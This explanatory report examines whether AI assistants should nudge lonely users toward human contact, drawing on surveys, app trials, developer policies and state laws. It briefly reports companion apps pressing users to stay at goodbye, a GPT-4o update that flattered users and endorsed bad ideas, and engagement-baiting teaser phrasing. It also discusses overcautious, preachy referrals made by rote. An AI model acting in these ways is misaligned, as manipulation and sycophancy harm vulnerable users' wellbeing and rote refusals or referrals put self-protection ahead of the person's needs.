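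The most common reason these people gave for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden or worry another person (62.4%). The next most common was that they feared being judged or misunderstood if they talked to someone (53%). Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. About 30% said professional help cost too much, and about 30% said it would take too long to get. One in five were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, for example, worried about going into hospital because nobody else could watch their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. The checklist included more reasons about relationships than about access to care, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two.

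Many of these people, then, had someone to talk to but decided not to. They would already know that friends can be supportive. If Ruth isn't ringing Dana because she thinks Dana is tired of her problems, a useful suggestion would have to address that fear, and the assistant has to know about the fear first. It would learn more by asking what makes the call difficult than by counting how often Ruth mentions her friends.

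Timing also matters. In the survey, 57% often or very often turned to AI to get through intense distress, and someone in the middle of a panic attack may take "is there a friend you could call?" as a request to go away. Varadarajan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. They asked participants to rank six replies to a person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. The favourite reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed crisis resources. Participants disagreed about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. Those who had had suicidal thoughts themselves showed a weaker preference for replies that pointed to outside help over replies that continued the conversation. This is no reason to withhold crisis resources, because people's opinions of a hypothetical reply don't establish which reply keeps them safe.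 But some of the people who most need others may be the least receptive when a chatbot suggests contacting someone.

### Which suggestions users accept

Most participants approved of suggestions to contact people. In the survey, participants reported how often an AI had behaved in each of 15 ways, and those who had experienced a behavior then said whether an AI should behave that way.

| What the AI did | Had experienced it | It should | It depends | It should not |
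|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped them organise their thoughts | 97% | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Suggested professional or crisis support | 89% | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Suggested contacting a friend, relative, peer or community | 85% | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| Offered another perspective or a reality check | 95% | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Encouraged them to keep talking to it | 77% | 33% | 53% | 14% |
| Discouraged them from talking to others, or suggested secrecy | 14% | 21% | 21% | 59% |
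| Agreed with everything they said | 74% | 7% | 25% | 69% |

(The paper's text puts approval of professional referrals at 97.9%, but its full breakdown of answers gives 80%.)

Only 2% of respondents completely rejected suggestions to contact a friend or relative. Almost a quarter said it depends on the situation, which is reasonable, since the relative could be violent. Approval might be lower among general users, because everyone in this survey had gone to a chatbot for emotional support, and people annoyed by its suggestions may have stopped using it. People who approve of a suggestion also may not act on it.

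Suggestions to contact people may work better when the assistant gives a reason for them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it justified the advice badly. If the same is true of social suggestions, "you said you miss arguing about novels, and the library has a group that does that" should work better than "it's important to stay connected".

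Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that developers test more practical kinds of help. An assistant could help someone think of a person they consider safe, write a short request for support, or ask when that person is free. It should neither promise that the other person will respond well nor treat the user's reluctance as a failing.

### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

Some US states now require companion apps to remind users at intervals that they are not talking to a person, in the hope that users will become less dependent on the app. Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, and Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, argue that these reminders could fail or do harm. Campos-Castillo explained their reasoning in an interview, Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026).

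Critics of reminding users that a chatbot isn't human point out that people who feel attached to chatbots already know this. The reminder might even strengthen their attachment by encouraging them to confide more. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and research on disclosure has found that sharing intimate details makes people feel closer.

Reminding users that a companion chatbot isn't real can also hurt them. Some take comfort in the chatbot but are sad about this fact, and each reminder brings the sadness back. The danger is greatest for people who have, or feel they have, nobody else. Campos-Castillo fears that telling them that their only companion is unreachable in this world could add to suicidal thoughts, including the idea of joining the chatbot in its own reality.

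Its authors acknowledge that this is an argument for doing research, and no trial has yet shown that reminders cause these harms. The argument also applies only partly to encouragement, because "would you like to find a group near you?" offers an isolated user a next step, while "I'm not a person" only takes something away. But a careless suggestion could hurt in the same way. If Ruth had no friends, "why not call one?" would remind her of that. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16% said AI was their only source of mental health support, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 48% of the others. An assistant that assumes its user has someone to call will be wrong most often about people like these.

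### Whether people act on what an AI suggests

People seem quite willing to follow an AI's personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants chose health, careers or relationships, and the researchers then randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem in that area and the rest to discuss their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The figure was 70.5% for those who had discussed relationships. Participants followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

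However, 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice from their conversation, which means many people will report following advice after almost any chat. Discussing a problem raised that share by about 16 percentage points. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised it from 73.6% to 77.7%, a small gain for a developer hoping that an assistant's memory will make its suggestions persuasive.

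Following the advice brought no clear benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower wellbeing than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the groups no longer differed. People who said they had followed the advice reported more improvement than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of the hobby group. People who were already improving their lives may have been more likely to act on any suggestion.

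For encouragement to contact people, 75.6% is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. The participants came to discuss a problem and expected advice, whereas Ruth asked for a weekend plan. The figure also covers all kinds of advice, and walking into a room of strangers is harder than going to bed earlier. Even wanting company may not be enough. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who used Replika felt a stronger desire to connect for two weeks, but their social health didn't change significantly.

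The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues has more direct evidence on contact. Participants whose AI had more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted after talking to it (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions of professional help had no detectable association with contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.39) or with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09).

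The odds of an event are the number of people it happens to divided by the number it doesn't happen to. Suppose 30 of every 100 people contact a friend, so the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.86, which corresponds to 46 people in 100. The share of people who contact a friend therefore rises by about half rather than doubling.

The direction of the association is clearer than its size, which also depends on what the researchers compared. Participants rated how often the AI made the suggestion on a five-point scale from "never" to "almost every time", but Varadarajan and colleagues do not state whether the odds double with each step on this scale or with some other unit. If it is each step, the odds would double four times between the bottom of the scale and the top, and the share who contact a friend would be 30% at the bottom and 87% at the top. If the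 comparison is only between people who hadn't received the suggestion and people who had, the shares would be 30% and 46%.

The suggestions may not have caused the contact. An assistant is more likely to suggest ringing a sister if the user has described her as kind, and people with kind sisters ring them more anyway. Users who had already decided to ring may have asked for help with what to say. Participants were also recalling a year of conversations, and those who contacted a friend may remember the suggestion more easily.

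A simple causal explanation is also less likely because suggestions to contact friends and family were more strongly associated with contacting a professional than suggestions to seek professional help were. Friends may have persuaded people to see a therapist, or people whose assistants talked about friends may have been more willing to seek help of any kind. The strongest predictor of contacting a professional was already being in therapy, which can explain the contact without any effect from a chatbot's suggestion.

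### How much nudges change behavior on average

Research on nudges in general might help fill the gap, but researchers disagree about how well nudges work. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 400 results from over 200 publications on subjects such as food, finance and energy use, and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If half of people would do something without a nudge, an effect of that size would raise the share to about two-thirds.

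Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias and calculated that the effect would be 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe. Later that year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias. They estimated an effect of 0.04, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.14. An effect that size would raise a 50% share to only about 52%.

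Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied a lot, so some nudges probably work well while many do nothing. An average across nudges as different as pension forms and cafeteria counters is a poor predictor of any particular nudge's effect.

Counting every trial an organisation runs, including those that find no effect, is a better way to avoid publication bias. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) did this in *RCTs to Scale* for two American organisations that design nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

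Encouragement will probably have less effect than the most successful nudges. In Mertens and colleagues' data, changes to the structure of a choice, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, had larger effects than information or reminders. Friendship has no such default, so if Ruth does nothing after the assistant mentions the book group, she stays at home.

A small effect can still be valuable if the suggestion has almost no downside. If ten million users mentioned spending their evenings alone, a rise of 1.4 percentage points in the share who contact someone would mean 140,000 more people doing so. But if the suggestion lowered each of the other users' wellbeing by one point, those 140,000 would need to gain about 70 points each for it to do more good than harm.

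### Trials of apps that encourage contact

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to use the same assistant with or without encouragement to contact people, and then measured how much they saw others. Two trials of apps for students come closest.

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, the wellbeing app that did not pressure users to stay when they said goodbye in De Freitas's audit. Its chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, encourages people to connect with others in real life, for instance by paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American colleges either to use the app at least two days a week or to wait for access. The trial lasted six weeks in autumn 2024.

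Loneliness fell in both groups, as it often does among students during a term, but it fell faster in the group with the app. The difference was about 0.05 points every two weeks on a three-question version of the UCLA scale, or 0.15 points over the whole trial. On the usual scoring, that is equivalent to one student in seven changing one answer by one step. The app group's sense of belonging on campus also rose slightly.

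Cachia and colleagues suspect that the app's focus on real-life connection contributed to the fall in loneliness, but their trial can't confirm this. The app also offered sympathetic conversation, journaling, breathing exercises and badges, while the comparison group got nothing. Any of these features could have helped, as could knowing that one was in the group that was supposed to improve. The reported outcomes did not include how many people students met. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and another author, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it.

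The other app, Nod, focused more on encouraging contact, though it wasn't a chatbot. It set first-year students "social challenges", such as getting someone a snack from the dining hall or asking a couple more questions when they felt like ending a conversation. It also gave them short exercises for reflecting on how each challenge had gone. Bruehlman-Senecal, Hook and colleagues (2020), in *Smartphone App to Address Loneliness Among College Students*, gave 100 students access immediately and made another 121 wait four weeks. They deliberately recruited many lonely students, who made up about half of the sample. The four-week survey was answered by 97% of participants.

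On average, the Nod app made no difference to loneliness after four weeks, but it seemed to help students who started with more symptoms of depression. These students were lonelier at four weeks than their less depressed peers only if they didn't have the app. The researchers had predicted that vulnerable students would benefit most, so this result is more convincing than one found by searching through subgroups, though it still needs repeating in a larger trial.

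This is encouraging for anyone who worries that suggestions will shame the people who most need company. But if the app helped the more depressed students and the average across all students didn't change, the other students probably did no better with it and may have done slightly worse.

Neither trial was large enough to detect an effect of the size nudges usually have. A trial would need about 17,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 31.4% in the share of users who contact a friend. Few academics could afford this, but the developer of a popular assistant could recruit that many users in a day and ask them two weeks later whom they had seen. For now, the best experimental evidence that changing AI use can increase contact comes from a trial without any suggestions, in which Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI for two weeks. The participants met others in person more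 often and spent no less time working.

### How the other person responds

If Ruth asks for company or help, she may get a better response than she expects. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley (2022), in which people underestimated how willing others would be to help them and how good helping would make those others feel, and overestimated how inconvenient it would be. In earlier experiments by Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake (2008), people who needed strangers to fill in a questionnaire expected to have to ask about twice as many as they actually did. Other research has found that people underestimate how connected they will feel after a deep conversation with a stranger.

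These findings are directly relevant to the fear of being a burden, and an assistant could mention them to Ruth without telling her how to live. They also suggest how that fear might persist. Varadarajan and colleagues propose that someone who always takes her troubles to an AI has fewer chances to find out whether other people would have been kind about them. This is a hypothesis, since their survey did not follow anyone over time.

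Filling in a questionnaire is a small favour, though, so people's willingness to do it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a friend's despair. Some relationships are unsafe, and some friends really are exhausted. Ruth also let Dana down, so the average stranger's generosity is a poor guide to what Dana will say.

Preparation might improve Ruth's chances. For *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked 17 Americans aged 20 to 25 what role a chatbot should play in situations such as telling someone close to them about their mental health. The participants wanted help deciding what to say and how much to reveal. One had told an AI how someone usually reacted, then asked how to raise a difficult subject without provoking that person and how to end the conversation if necessary. But Liu and Ishfaq warn that this kind of help can leave the user doing all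 the work of the relationship and discourage give and take. If Ruth has rehearsed a polished account of her own exhaustion, she may forget to ask about the day off that Dana wasted.

Contact goes well more easily when the other person has already agreed to it, as the students' partners had in the trial that UBC describes. An assistant can't arrange that with Dana, but people who run a book group usually expect newcomers.

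## How developers set the default and what users can change

Whether Ruth's assistant tells her about the book group depends mostly on the company that makes it. The company writes a policy for how the assistant should behave, trains a model to follow it, and tests the model before release. It can then add hidden instructions to Ruth's conversations, and she can add her own. The assistant's behavior can drift from the policy at any of these stages, so the policy is only a rough guide to what the assistant will tell her.

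### OpenAI's ranked rules

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec, which gives each rule a rank according to who can override it. In the version dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) used five ranks. ("Developer" there means a business that builds an app on OpenAI's models.)

| Rank | Who can override it | A rule at this rank |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, by any instruction in a conversation | Support the user's connection to the wider world |
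| System | OpenAI | Comply with the law |
| Developer | OpenAI or the business that built the app | Suggest a licensed professional where appropriate |
| User | Users too, if they say so explicitly | Gently encourage further support when users discuss their mental health |
| Guideline | Users too, even by implication | Never avoid a subject only because it is sensitive |

The root rule in the table was new in that version, under the heading "Respect real-world ties". It also barred the assistant from any relationship that would undermine a user's capacity or desire for meaningful relationships with people. Neither Ruth nor a business running a companion app on OpenAI's models could switch this off. This was an unusual choice for OpenAI, which wrote in the same document that it prefers to put as many rules as possible at the lowest rank to avoid being paternalistic.

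The rule did more to stop an assistant from drawing users away from their friends than to make it encourage them to make friends. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they feel a little lonely tonight. In the approved reply, the assistant sympathizes, offers to talk and asks what would help most, but doesn't mention other people. In the rejected reply, the assistant says it wishes it could hold the user. In another example, a user says their friends never understand them and is thinking of cutting them all off. In the approved reply, the assistant warns that this might leave the user feeling more alone, and asks whether they have thought of telling their friends how they feel or talking to someone else they trust.

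In these examples, a plan to withdraw from people prompts encouragement, but loneliness alone does not. The user who plans to withdraw may be about to do something hard to undo, while the question about what would help lets the lonely user ask for company. The difference is still surprising, since the lonely user has more or less said they want it. Ruth, who finds the assistant easier than people but hasn't given anyone up, is somewhere between these two users.

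OpenAI also told its models never to steer users toward the model's own agenda, whether by manipulation or by leaving things out. Strictly speaking, an assistant that mentions the book group because OpenAI wants it to support real-world ties isn't following its own agenda, but Ruth might not care, since someone is steering her either way. Leaving out the group could also be steering, if the assistant knew about it and wanted to keep her talking. OpenAI gave the ban itself no rank, but it made the rules grouped under it, such as presenting an objective point of view, user-level rules or guidelines.

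Another root rule said that when users leave their goals unsaid, models should assume they have those of an average, reasonable person, with a weak preference for things like kindness and self-actualization. Most people want friends, so this gives an assistant some reason to guess that Ruth would welcome company. Mill distrusted general presumptions of this kind. OpenAI limited the harm by letting any instruction override the assumption, including one that Ruth only implied.

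### The promise about time

OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its models from pursuing revenue for the company. In the Spec's example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved reply says the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this section of the Spec as a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

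The word "non-beneficial" means that if OpenAI decided Ruth's evenings with ChatGPT were good for her, it could train the model to lengthen them and still keep its promise. A promise not to use time as a target at all would be stricter and easier to understand. Outsiders would struggle to check either promise, because they can read the replies but can't see what the company rewarded in training.

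They do get occasional clues. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in March 2026 reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in ChatGPT's replies, such as "You'll never believe…" ChatGPT, a general assistant, had been using a milder form of the tactic that kept people longest in the experiments on companion apps, which was to hint that there was something left to say. OpenAI does not explain how the habit arose, and training on users' approval could have produced it without anyone intending it.

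### The 2026 revision

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced the 2025 text with a version built around five values, one of which is human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new texts line by line, writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the ranking of instructions is fundamentally unchanged and that the two versions are similar in philosophy and in practice.

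The new text is more explicit about paternalism. OpenAI wants its models to consider how users might respond to relevant information or more time to think. But a model should not treat a decision it predicts someone will eventually make as one they have already made. It should also check with users when there is a new opportunity they might want. Under this guidance, the assistant could ask Ruth whether the book group appeals to her, but it could not plan a sociable weekend just because it expects her to be grateful later.

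Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show a model what to do in hard cases. In one passage, a user might regret sending an angry email. Most people would welcome a warning then, but far fewer would welcome one before a quiet weekend, and the passage doesn't help a model estimate how many would.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put safety ahead of other goals and have ChatGPT nudge teenagers towards trusted adults and offline relationships, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Revises Model Spec to Put Teen Safety First on ChatGPT*. Many people who object to paternalism towards adults would accept this for teenagers. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved users into the teenage version of ChatGPT if they give an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according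 to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager would therefore get the teenage default too.

### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains what the company wants and why, with few fixed rules. It asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or dishonest. In its example, a user wants help fixing some code and adds that their boss will fire them if it doesn't work. Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Ruth's remark about finding people hard work also comes with a practical request, and may or may not be an invitation to discuss it.

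The constitution also argues against encouraging people by rote. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not serve the person, Askell and colleagues fear Claude would learn more broadly that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic presents this hypothesis about how training generalises as its current understanding. A rule to mention friends whenever a user is alone might have the same effect.

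Anthropic judges a person's reliance on Claude by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it is good for them and not out of compulsion. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of danger.

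Anthropic and OpenAI both let adults turn off some suggestions of support. Anthropic leans further towards encouragement, since it wants Claude to show some positive interest in the user's other relationships. A version of Claude that followed this guidance closely would probably mention other people at some point to a user who kept coming back lonely. But careful readers could disagree about whether "showing that it cares" means one remark a month or one in every conversation. It is easier to tell when OpenAI's models break a rule, because the company has published examples of replies it would reject.

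### From the document to the reply

Neither document guarantees what a model will do. OpenAI tries to write rules that are up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and gives several reasons why the models fall short. Training can lag behind a change in the rules or accidentally teach something that conflicts with them. It also can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason and then fail in a new situation. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI repeats this warning in the latest version of its rules.

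OpenAI's best-documented attempt to bring ChatGPT's replies on emotional reliance closer to its desired behavior was an October 3, 2025 update to the default model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of that behavior by 65% to 80% across several subjects. In its post about sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported reductions of about 80% for emotional reliance, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and 65% for psychosis and mania.

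The company first wrote definitions of good and bad replies, then estimated how often ChatGPT's replies in real use failed to meet them. It also had clinicians judge replies to difficult conversations and ran an automated test. For emotional reliance, the results were:

| Conversations | Older model | Fall in unwanted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Recent real use | Previous default | About 80% |
| Difficult cases, judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% |
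| Difficult cases, scored automatically | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 94% (from 50% of replies to 3%) |

OpenAI reported the automated result as a rise in compliance from 50% to 97%, which is a 94% fall in non-compliant replies. The update looks about twice as effective by this measure as by the clinicians' judgments. The clinicians used a different older model for comparison, and people may be stricter than software. They also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across subjects, so even experts were not entirely clear on what counts as a good reply.

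A percentage fall also doesn't show how common the problem was at first. If 10 in every 100 relevant replies had been unwanted, a fall of 80% would leave two. If 50 had been unwanted, it would leave ten. All of these figures measure how closely ChatGPT followed OpenAI's wishes, not whether any users contacted their friends. A company that wanted its chatbot to be as clingy as possible could write its own definitions, train the model to meet them and announce an equally large improvement.

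### Users who missed the old model

Some users want more warmth than developers think is good for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that the new model was cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and later explained that some of them preferred the older model's warmth and conversational style. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when by its account only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

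That figure is a poor measure of how much the change mattered. A rule about emotional reliance will mostly affect a small group, which probably includes the people who regularly confided in GPT-4o. Their complaints don't prove that the old model was good for them, since people also complain when they lose something that was harming them.

The complaints were partly about tone and partly about being lectured, which developers can address separately. Whether a reply is affectionate or curt, it can mention a user's book group or leave other people out. Most of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed approved of suggestions to contact a friend or relative. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, it said it was working to fix replies that were too cautious or preachy.

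ChatGPT's tone and style also keep changing. OpenAI lists five such updates between January and May 2026. In January it made the default personality more conversational, and less than three weeks later it made replies "more measured and grounded". A change like that might make Ruth, who talks to her assistant every night, feel that it liked her less, though someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets might not notice.

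### What companion apps promise

Companion-app makers often describe their aims in terms that Anthropic could accept. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, argued in a 2024 TED talk that AI companions could be very dangerous if companies designed them to hold people's attention, and that they should aim at human flourishing instead. But Replika has also advertised itself as a companion that is "always on your side", which fits less well with telling users when they owe someone an apology. De Freitas and colleagues also found that Replika was one of several apps that pressed users to stay when they said goodbye.

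Character.AI presents itself mainly as entertainment, which makes clingy behavior from its chatbots easier to defend, because a jealous character in a story isn't advising anyone to drop their friends. But Zhang and colleagues found that many of its users think of their chatbot as a friend or companion. A policy written for fiction won't protect people who use the product for friendship.

These apps differ from general assistants more in how much outsiders can check than in what their makers say about loneliness. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough of their rules for critics to cite them against the companies. A speech about flourishing is harder to use this way because it contains no sample replies and nobody has said whether flourishing takes priority over selling subscriptions.

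### A test that takes a side

When outsiders test assistants, companies aren't evaluating their own products, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good reply. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built HumanAgencyBench, which measures how well assistants support people's control over their own lives. Its six parts include tests of whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, encourages learning and leaves important decisions to the user. Another language model scores the replies.

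One part of the benchmark, "Maintain Social Boundaries", gives assistants higher scores for keeping their distance when users treat them as friends or partners. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that this value is contested. Danaher, who defends friendship with robots, would presumably give some of the same replies low scores where the benchmark gives high ones, and vice versa. Someone who has thought it over and wants an AI companion could also object that an assistant that turns her down limits her control over her life, though the benchmark counts the refusal as supporting that control.

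The parts can also conflict. Another part, "Avoid Value Manipulation", penalises assistants that try to change what users value. Anthropic's models supported human agency most overall but did worst on this part. A model that often tells people how to live might well score highly for directing them to friends and badly for moralising. An average of the six parts would hide this difference.

Suppose a test includes 100 users who say they like talking to an assistant more than to people, and 40 of them would welcome a suggestion to spend time with other people. One assistant makes the suggestion to all 100, and another makes it to only 30 of the 40. If the test rewards every suggestion, the first assistant scores 100 and the second scores 30. If it rewards doing what each user would endorse, the first scores 40 and the second scores 90, because it also gets credit for the 60 users who didn't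 want the suggestion. A developer that trained its model to do well on the first version of the test would lower its score on the second.

### What users can change

Ruth can change her assistant's behavior in several ways. According to OpenAI, she can choose a base style in ChatGPT and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. These settings affect how the assistant talks more than whether it mentions the book group. To change that, she would have to write an instruction, such as "tell me about local events, but only once a week".

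Ruth's instruction may not last. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same rank, and ChatGPT drops the older parts of a conversation when it grows too long for the model to process. OpenAI noted that users may not know which parts are still available to the model. Ruth could ask the assistant in June to stop mentioning clubs, and it could start again by August. Saving the request as a standing instruction or a memory would help. The 2026 version has a section on how models should use memories, which Mowshowitz describes as telling them to adapt to what they know without generalising too far from it. That would be useful here, since "no clubs this week, I'm exhausted" is only a temporary request.

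If Ruth uses an app that another business built on the same model, that business may have added instructions that she can't see and wouldn't know to dispute. OpenAI allows such businesses to replace the model's neutral stance on a disputed subject with a particular opinion, and accepts that users may not know about it.

Most people keep the default settings. In a study of an American company's pension plan, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) found that 86% of new employees participated when the company enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up. ChatGPT users behave similarly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August 2025 that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day rose from less than 1%, when they had to select one themselves, to 7% after GPT-5 began choosing for them. Among Plus subscribers, the share rose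 from 7% to 24%. Changes in usage limits may explain some of the rise.

Whether encouragement is opt-in or opt-out therefore matters a great deal. Take 100 users, and suppose again that a suggestion gives 5 points to each user it suits and takes 1 point from each of the others. Only five users ever use the setting, and they always choose correctly. A third option is to ask everyone once, in which case each user loses 0.1 points through irritation. Suppose that 80% of those who would gain say yes, as do 10% of the others.

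| Default | If 30 of 100 would gain | If 10 of 100 would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Off until users turn it on | +25 | +25 |
| On until users turn it off | +85 | −35 |
| Ask everyone once | +103 | +21 |

With these invented numbers, opt-out does well only if many people would gain, and nobody has measured how many would. Asking users does well in both cases. It also depends least on the developer's opinion of how people should live, although the wording of the question still matters. But people skip questions when setting up an app, so a developer would have to decide what to do about those who don't answer.

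### Roles and promises made in advance

Anderson and colleagues would let users of their proposed wellbeing mode choose a role for the assistant. Suppose the choices were concierge, collaborator and coach, and Ruth asked for help planning her weekend. A concierge would plan it as she asked. A collaborator would discuss with her what she wanted from it. A coach would remind her that she had hoped to make friends this year and ask what had come of that.

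Roles are easier to understand than a page of settings, and someone who chooses a coach has agreed to be pushed a little. But few people want the same role for everything. Ruth might like a coach for her running and a concierge for her weekends, and a single choice wouldn't give her both. The names also affect what people choose. "Coach" suggests self-improvement and "concierge" suggests a hotel, so a developer could get more people to accept encouragement by changing the label.

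A more serious problem is that people are often upset when they decide how an assistant should treat them. A user might type "never tell me to talk to anyone again" at two in the morning after an argument. The assistant should stop making the suggestion at once, because arguing would be useless and unkind. It is less clear whether the instruction should still apply months later. One solution is to let it lapse after a few weeks and then ask, when the user seems calm, whether they still want it.

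Letting all of a user's instructions expire would be dangerous for a woman who has cut off contact with her violent father. If she tells an assistant never to mention her family, it should not ask a month later whether she has changed her mind. The developer could let general instructions about socializing lapse but keep instructions about particular people until the user withdraws them.

Ruth could also bind herself in advance. When she feels well in September, she might ask the assistant to keep suggesting company in November even if she tells it to stop. People sometimes want this kind of help. In the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a urine test for nicotine six months later. Only 11% signed up, but people who were offered the account were three percentage points more likely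 to pass the test than those who weren't, and a surprise test after a year found a similar difference.

This supports offering such commitments but not imposing them, since nearly nine in ten smokers turned the account down. Holding people to an earlier plan is also easier to justify for smoking than for solitude. A smoker who wants to quit in September and wants a cigarette in November probably hasn't found a good new reason to smoke, whereas Ruth may have discovered by November that she likes her own company. She would need a way to end the commitment, perhaps by confirming the next day that she wants the suggestions to stop. The 2025 Model Spec had no such delay, and because later instructions overrode earlier ones, Ruth's "not tonight" would have cancelled the plan she made in September. OpenAI would have to build the delay into the product.

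### Whether developers should be the ones to decide

The practical argument for letting developers set the default is that they know more than anyone else about how people use their products and can act on it quickly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later, faster than any legislature could have acted. Developers have to choose some default anyway, and they can test two on large groups of users and compare the results.

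However, the same episode shows why speed isn't enough. OpenAI released the flattering version partly because users in its trials had liked it, and it gave too little weight to the concerns of its own testers, some of whom thought something was off.

Both companies are fairly open about their interests. OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its three main goals for the Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues call Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success. The desire to keep subscribers gives a company reason to favour warmth and long conversations, but the risk of lawsuits gives it reason to send people elsewhere at the first sign of trouble, whether or not that helps them. If the assistant suggests that Ruth talk to someone else, she can't tell from the reply whether the suggestion is meant to help her or to protect the company.

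Another question is who gave developers the authority to set the default. According to OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to its Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. The company accepts that deciding what is helpful involves value judgements that greater intelligence can't settle. It collects public criticism, and in 2025 it asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. This is better than asking nobody, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, and the people it asked had no power to replace it.

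OpenAI also says it does not want models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would make it a judge of morality on a very broad scale. Yet it gave its rule on real-world ties the highest rank, so no user can remove it. The best defence is that the rule mainly restrains OpenAI's own product. A company doesn't need a public mandate to stop its chatbot from competing with people's friends, just as a bar doesn't need one to stop its staff from pushing drinks on someone who is trying to leave.

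Encouraging Ruth to go out is harder to justify in this way, because it relies on a claim about what would be good for her. Developers could test that claim with the kind of large trial that few academics can afford. Figures on how often a model follows its developer's rules would not test it, because Ruth might object to the rules themselves.

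## What regulators require and where their authority ends

Legislators answer to voters and can overrule developers. Their rules bind every company, including those that profit when people stay at home and chat. So far, legislators have used this power mainly to protect children. Adults get much less protection, and neither California nor New York requires an assistant to suggest that someone like Ruth see more people.

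### Which rules are in force

New York's first law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on January 1, 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws. Hawaii's is also in force, and the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require some disclosure that the chatbot is an AI and a protocol for users who mention suicide. Most add protections for minors, and several forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. China introduced its own rules on July 15, 2026.

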